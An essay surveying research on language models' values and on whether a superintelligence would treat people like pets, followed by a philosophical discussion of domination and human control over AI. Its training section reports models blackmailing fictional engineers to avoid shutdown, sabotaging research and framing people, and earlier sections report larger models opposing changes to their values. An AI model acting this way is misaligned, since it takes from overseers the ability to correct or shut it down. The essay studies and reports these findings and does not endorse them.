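Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Some models favour one letter when they have no preference between the outcomes, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and usually repeated it ten times.

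They then placed the outcomes on a scale of value. Each outcome x has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between the averages, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. The model picks each outcome half the time if there is no gap, and picks the one with the higher average 84% of the time if the gap equals the combined spread. A single scale fits well only if the choices are consistent, and in the largest models they mostly were. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

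To compare how AI models value different people, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for their value, U = a × ln N + b, for each group. They used the curves to calculate exchange rates, meaning the number of lives in one group that has the same value as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the exchange rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The model also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people.

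These ratios sound more extreme than the choices behind them, because the logarithm turns small differences into large ratios. If a is 0.2 for both groups, for example, a gap of 0.46 between their values of b, on a scale from about −3 to 3, gives an exchange rate of ten to one. Half that gap gives about three to one. The ranking of the groups is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

Two other results concern power rather than affection. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which would matter if people needed to correct them. But they were less attracted to outcomes that gave AI coercive power.

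### Do the preferences hold, and do they guide behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings survived translation, typing errors, rewording and unrelated software logs placed before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task, having five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

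The broad order hardly changed, but 61% of the 50 outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two of these settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their values was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. This is a ratio of positions on the scale, not a number of lives, so it is not comparable with GPT-4o's ten to one. Rankings within the categories of human life, animals and self-preservation were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task.

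A model may choose whatever suits the essay, and Trhlik and colleagues do not distinguish a change in its preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. Either explanation makes it hard to infer a model's attitude to people from one set of questions.

A preference also has to affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistent rankings in seven newer models. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Some outcomes were high in the model's ranking, such as saving the lives it valued most, and others were low. Judges who did not know which outcome each text was written for preferred the text for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

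A direct appeal for effort produced the preferred text 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. So their ranking of human lives did not motivate them in these tasks, although a strong aversion to harm apparently did.

Other evidence is more mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had little consistent effect on how well the models did their tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Preferences seem to influence some actions but not others, and nobody can yet predict which ones.

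### Would an AI swerve for a pig?

People would be less capable than a superintelligence, so the nearest available test is how models treat animals. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models controlled two tractors in a simulated farm game. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took two units of fuel from a plentiful supply. Every model almost always avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so misunderstanding the controls does not explain the animals' deaths.

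One version of the instructions said that drivers would be scored on their crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal it met.

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
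| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When the instructions mentioned morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that "a pig is a living creature" and spent fuel to avoid it. Without that mention, it called a pig in the same position "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". When the instructions mentioned morality but the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched off, it ran over 94% of the animals.

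Even with the reminder, the effect depended heavily on the rest of the instructions. Removing four points about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, cut the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 39% to about 4%, and for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 18% to about 3%. Sonnet 5 also drove over more animals when detours used more fuel, from 17% when a detour used one unit to 39% when it used eight.

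No real pig was at risk, and several models described the task as a game in their reasoning, so they might behave differently with a real tractor. It is also unclear whether they spared animals out of concern or to raise their morality score. Sparing them only for the score would be even less like affection.

All nine models in the study drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because those animals are worth money. If so, the models had learned a common human reason for protecting animals, but that reason would not protect people once they had no economic value to machines.

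Models also overlook harm to animals when a user's request points towards it. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book outings for enthusiastic tourists who did not mention animal welfare. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided animal exploitation 64.7% of the time and the two worst 19%, while random booking would have avoided it 65% of the time. These scores partly reflect obedience, because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to the request. When the instructions described the travel company as caring about people, animals and places, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

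The models were more likely to avoid activities whose cruelty gets more public attention, so their treatment of animals seems to depend heavily on which practices people have already criticised. They booked a harmless alternative to swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but to a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time.

### Whether intelligence is what counts

Speciesism means treating a being worse because of its species. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that expressed speciesist attitudes, such as delight in a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that earlier GPT models did not reject speciesist practices either, and noted that developers train models to avoid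 content that harms humans but not content that harms animals.

In another test, the model could rescue only one of two sinking boats. Seven models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, favoring humans more strongly than adults or children did in earlier studies. A third test suggests a less reassuring explanation for this preference.

Jotautaitė and colleagues described a dying human and a dying chimpanzee to seven models, and said how mentally capable each was. When the two were equally capable, all seven models favoured neither, whereas people in an earlier study had favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models chose the chimpanzee and two favoured neither. The researchers tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental capacity rather than to species.

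A superintelligence that kept this principle would have a reason to rank people below itself and other AIs. It might still treat people well, since ranking someone lower in an emergency does not mean neglecting them at other times. The result could also come from the question, which described little besides mental capacity. The models might give weight to any trait a question emphasised.

Animals are an imperfect stand-in for people, because developers train models to be helpful to people, not to animals. Current models' poor treatment of animals therefore does not mean that later models would treat people poorly, but it does show that current models have no dependable concern for less capable creatures in general.

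### Can developers train care?

Developers can change what models say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. It is harder to train a disposition that holds in situations unlike those in training.

In earlier tests, Claude and other companies' models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then measured how often each version chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

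| Training data | Size, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Examples of AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging, because training on examples in which Claude only advises a person facing a dilemma improved what Claude did when it had to act for itself. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

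The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. They suspect that models without suitable training fall back on what they learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

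Training on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought the problem was solved. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Compassion for one group can also extend to others. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers trained models to associate a helpful, honest assistant with compassion for animals. The models also showed more compassion for humans and for beings that the training data had never mentioned.

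It is less certain that such training changes a model's motives. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. A superintelligence would face choices that no training data covered, such as what to do with people it no longer needed. Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations therefore matters more to the pet comparison than a model's score on any one test.

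Kutasov and colleagues mostly measured restraint, which is different from affection. An AI that doesn't care about people could still refuse to blackmail them because it follows rules. Reliable restraint might keep people safe, but it would not give an AI a reason to look after them.

### Mothers instead of owners

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to aim for more than restraint. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain more control. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient will fail.

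His only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

This is a more attractive model than pet ownership, because a good parent wants what is good for the child, while owners have often bred pets to suit themselves.

The main difficulty is producing the parental instinct, which humans owe to evolution. AI training favours models that score well and please users, which could produce a system that flatters people instead of caring for them. Most of the models on the simulated farm had to be told that morality counts before they would spare a pig, whereas a mother protects her child without being told. Training Claude to give ethical advice shows that better methods can help, but nobody has shown that they can produce a motive as strong and lasting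 as a parent's.

Even a successful copy of the instinct might not protect everyone. Parents usually care most about their own children, and some have harmed other people for their children's benefit. An AI would have to regard all of humanity as its child, and keep doing so after it built successors, which it might more easily see as its offspring.

Hinton's example also overstates a baby's control. Crying gets a baby food and comfort, but its mother decides where it lives and what it may touch, and overrules it for its own good. Children eventually outgrow their mother's control, but people might never outgrow a superintelligence's. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

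## Whether a well-treated pet's life would be acceptable for humans

Suppose developers make a superintelligence that cares about people. Everyone is safe and healthy, nobody has to work, and the AI rarely interferes in anyone's life. People cannot overrule it or switch it off, but they have little reason to try. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that even this outcome would be a disaster, because people would no longer be free.

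*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) argues that if life as a pet is bad, and is the best that superintelligence can offer humans, people can decide against building it without working out the odds of anything worse. The paper compares this to boarding a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely, but nobody would board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived.

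### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) sets out its modern form. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, being free meant having no "boss". A slave was unfree however much the master allowed, because the slave still depended on the master's will.

Republicans call this dependence domination. In the definition that Sparrow uses, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

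1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. "Arbitrary" means unchecked, so even a fair, wise and generous decision can be arbitrary. Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and choosing one's company.

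Kindness affects how a master uses power, but none of the conditions for domination concerns how power is used. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire staff for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The staff speak with permission that the employer could withdraw. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's image of open doors, which do not make people free if a doorkeeper can close them at will.

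Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of their power to interfere. Sparrow argues that nobody could pass this test with a superintelligence, because people would have reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please their owners. He concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to pursue AI research at all.

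### Three ways of living with superintelligence

Sparrow's argument is about an AI that nobody can control, but people might live with superintelligence under other arrangements. In all three arrangements below, AI can interfere in people's most important choices, so whether each is acceptable depends on whether that power is arbitrary.

| Arrangement | Can people check the power? | Is it domination? |
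|---|---|---|
| A kind AI that nobody can overrule | No | Yes |
| An AI whose decisions people can contest and reverse | Yes, if reversal works without the AI's consent | No, if the check is real and widely shared |
| Several AIs that check one another | Only if people can set the checks in motion | Usually, though less severe |

A kind AI that nobody can overrule would be in the same position as the Roman master. It might consult people before every decision and follow their wishes, but it could stop doing so whenever it liked. Sparrow says that a government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens who reject its justifications can ultimately overthrow it, but they could not overthrow this AI.

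An AI whose decisions people can reverse need not dominate them, just as a central bank need not. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that central banks can be independent partly because legislators can change their mandates, and sometimes do. A legal right to override a superintelligence is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. If the override works only because the AI chooses to obey, the AI still dominates people, however kindly it treats them.

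People would also have to know when to use the override. Legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, but a superintelligence might understand and influence every measure people used to judge it. The override could also weaken without a coup, through transfers of power that were each democratic and possibly sensible. Rost describes legislatures that hand over one field after another because the AI does better in each, until people have little left to decide.

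It also matters who holds the override. If only a company's directors had it, the AI would not dominate them, but they could use the AI to dominate everyone else. Spreading control across the whole population helps, but Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. Democratic majorities already have this power, and control of a superintelligence would greatly increase it.

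Rost leaves the case of several AIs largely open, but suggests that mutual checks might reduce both domination and the risk of a single catastrophic failure. If each AI could stop the others from harming people, people would have real protection, but only of the kind a small country has between rival empires. The country may be safe for a century because each empire keeps the others out, yet it has no say if they agree to divide it. Pettit allows that a collective agent can dominate, so AIs acting together could too. To escape domination, people would need some way to enforce the checks themselves, such as courts that they controlled and that the AIs could not ignore.

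### Does unused power take anything away?

Sparrow's conclusion does not follow if freedom means only that nobody interferes, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that it concerns the area in which people can act without interference by others. A superintelligence that left people alone would not shrink that area.

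Matthew Kramer, who defends this view, imagines a giant who could enslave a village but hates the idea and goes to live in the hills. If the giant will almost certainly never interfere, it seems odd to say the villagers have lost their freedom.

Kramer and a fellow defender, Ian Carter, partly account for power by weighting future interference by its probability. If a kind AI had a 1% chance each year of turning against people, the chance over 50 years would be about 40%, which is a large loss of expected freedom. They also count combinations of actions. People might be free to criticise the AI and free to keep its favour, but not free to do both. So the two views disagree much less about an AI that might change than about one that certainly won't.

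For that second kind of AI, Goldwater identifies the remaining dispute, which is over what makes a slave unfree. Carter and Kramer concede that, on their account, a slave's exposure to interference is a matter of likelihood and not part of what slavery is. Pettit thinks this misses why a slave is unfree. Carter and Kramer's view has the odd result that slaves could become freer by flattering their masters, since flattery makes interference less likely.

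The giant is also a poor model for most kinds of superintelligence, because it leaves. An AI that ran the power stations, hospitals and courts could not avoid using its power. If two families wanted the same house, or a town wanted a dam that would flood a valley, the AI would have to settle the dispute or choose who would. The example fits an AI that moves to another solar system much better than one that keeps people as pets.

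### An AI that cannot want to harm people

A harder case for Sparrow is an AI designed so that it cannot want to harm anyone. Its power is hard to call arbitrary if nothing could lead it to use that power badly. Sparrow answers that a guarantee of good motives is not enough, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. Only an AI that was unable to act against human interests would leave people free. He doubts that people could build one, and questions whether a machine with such fixed desires would be an agent. Fixing its goals could also lock in a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

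His doubt about agency is the weakest of these points. As Luck replies, a decent person cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun and is still fully an agent. The possibility of a mistake is more serious. An AI that could never want to harm people could still overrule them for what it considered their own good, and Luck quotes Pettit calling such paternalism "an exemplar of domination". People would be free only if the AI were unable to want to override their decisions. That is a different design goal from kindness, and the tests of present models fall far short of guaranteeing either.

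Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. They think such systems could even make people freer by replacing officials who use their own discretion. But they are discussing systems that apply rules, such as cameras that issue traffic fines, not machines that make plans. They also accept that a system can transmit the will of the people who made it, as when a bank's software decides who gets a loan. If a few engineers fixed a superintelligence's goals and nobody could change them afterwards, every later generation would live under the engineers' decision.

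### Published replies to Sparrow

Luck's article is the fullest direct reply. Luck points out that Sparrow's premises also imply that people should not want God to exist. An all-powerful, perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. People who would still welcome God must reject one of the premises. Luck suggests replacing the premise that people should want to be free with a more modest one, that they should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

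To support this, Luck imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, comes to fear other civilisations and sets out to destroy them all. An AI that could never act against human wishes would let this happen, while one that dominated people could stop it. Parents also dominate their children, who would be worse off if nobody could.

The argument about God will not persuade everyone. The atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, and suspected that his "cosmic authority problem" was common. Luck's imagined future is more persuasive. Republicans can answer that governments already restrain dangerous people under laws that citizens control, but in Luck's story the citizens themselves have gone wrong. So domination might sometimes be justified despite its harm. That doesn't make it harmless, or mean that people should accept it permanently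 to guard against a rare emergency. Parents' power is easier to justify because it ends when their children grow up.

Luck does not claim, and is not particularly confident, that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) consider Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. People who did not understand it would have to trust that its intentions were good.

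The philosopher Niko Kolodny's rival to Pettit's theory also bears on Sparrow's conclusion. As Pettit describes it, Kolodny's theory holds that the main evil is being another person's inferior, a relation that can exist only between natural persons. On that view, neither a superintelligence nor a company could be someone's social superior. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable, but thinks it is less so than being inferior to another human. By that standard, a world in which everyone was equally subject to an AI might be better than one in which a few people commanded it.

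### How well lives go

On a welfare view, how good an arrangement is depends on how well people live under it. Butler thought people would be better off as machines' domestic animals, and Luck quotes Wozniak as saying, "We want to be the family pet". People who already live well can dismiss this idea more easily. Sparrow compares the AI's subjects with the citizens of a well-run republic, but many people have never lived in one. Someone who is poor, ill and ruled by a dictator already has a master, and would gain a great deal by exchanging that master for a kind and competent one.

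Rost says the strongest case for rule by AI is that it would produce good results, but points out that people need an independent way to tell whether the results are good. A superintelligence might be the only one able to judge whether its own measures of success captured what people valued. Even someone who cares only about welfare therefore has a reason to want, as insurance, a way for people to override the AI, unless it is certain to stay kind.

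The answer also depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, a happy pet lacks nothing, and the same would be true of the people in Musk's example whom a machine keeps full of dopamine. If it is getting what one wants, most people would lose something, because they want to run their own lives. But a superintelligence could give people everything they want by making them want less, as breeders have done with animals. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, self-direction may be one of those things, and the welfare view would then be much closer to Sparrow's.

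### What the philosophy of pets implies

Philosophers disagree about whether real pets have acceptable lives, and their reasons give different answers when people take the animals' place.

Tuan, the geographer who distinguished pets from victims, called affection "dominance with a human face" rather than the opposite of dominance. His examples include goldfish bred into bizarre shapes, bonsai trees, and the dwarfs whom European courts kept for amusement. Owners could be sincerely fond of them while reshaping or humiliating them. If humans were the pets, proof that a superintelligence loved them would not settle whether it would respect them. A better sign would be how it treated people who were inconvenient, ungrateful, or ugly by its standards.

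Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka are more hopeful. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that because humans brought domestic animals into their society and made them dependent, they owe these animals membership in it. They want dogs and cows to be fellow citizens, with a right to stay where they live, a share in the public good and some influence on the rules, through humans who know them well enough to interpret what they want. They borrow the idea from the disability movement, which holds that someone can need constant help and still be a full citizen.

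This answers part of Sparrow's argument, because it denies that depending on a more capable being is degrading in itself. Unlike dogs, people under a superintelligence could also state their own wishes. But they might be no more able to enforce their citizenship against AI than animals would be against humans. *Zoopolis* also proposes treating wild animals as sovereign communities with their own territory. For people, that would mean self-government in a protected homeland, which most would probably prefer to life as pets, though it would last only as long as the superintelligence respected the border.

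Gary Francione, a legal scholar, thinks keeping pets is wrong however well their owners treat them. He objects that the law treats animals as property, so their interests give way to their owners', and that people have bred pets to depend on humans for their whole lives. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton, who live with rescued dogs, say people should care for the animals that already exist but stop breeding more. They would not let the last two dogs in the world breed, even if every puppy were sure of a loving home.

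Francione's principle condemns keeping humans as pets even more clearly than keeping animals, since humans can live independently. But his remedy is alarming when applied to humans, because a superintelligence that shared his view might look after everyone now alive and prevent any more births. Setting people free would be better, but it would work only while they could still support themselves. After many generations of comfortable dependence, they might be no more able than dogs to live independently.

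A life that is good for a pet dog could still be bad for a human. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals have an interest in avoiding suffering but no interest in liberty for its own sake, because they do not form and revise plans for their lives. Humans do, so a well-kept dog's contentment is little evidence that the same life would be good for a person.

### Whether self-government matters in itself

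In two imaginary worlds, people live exactly the same lives, with the same friends, health, work and feelings. In the first, they could change how the AI treats them but are happy with things as they are. In the second, they could change nothing, but never discover this because they never try. Someone who thinks the worlds are equally good values self-government only for what it produces, and should accept a superintelligence that is certain to stay kind. Thinking the second world is worse means valuing self-government for more than its effect on welfare, so its loss has to count even when nobody suffers.

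Rost describes a similar principle in politics, where communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would do it better. People also seem to value control for its own sake in small matters. In an experiment published in 2014, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that people gave up money to keep control of a decision. The experiment doesn't show that people are right to want control, and its stakes were tiny compared with an end to war or disease.

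People who value self-government for its own sake can still disagree about how much welfare to give up for it. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. An obvious candidate is when doing so would prevent extinction. But those people would also be choosing for their descendants, who would have no power to reverse the decision.
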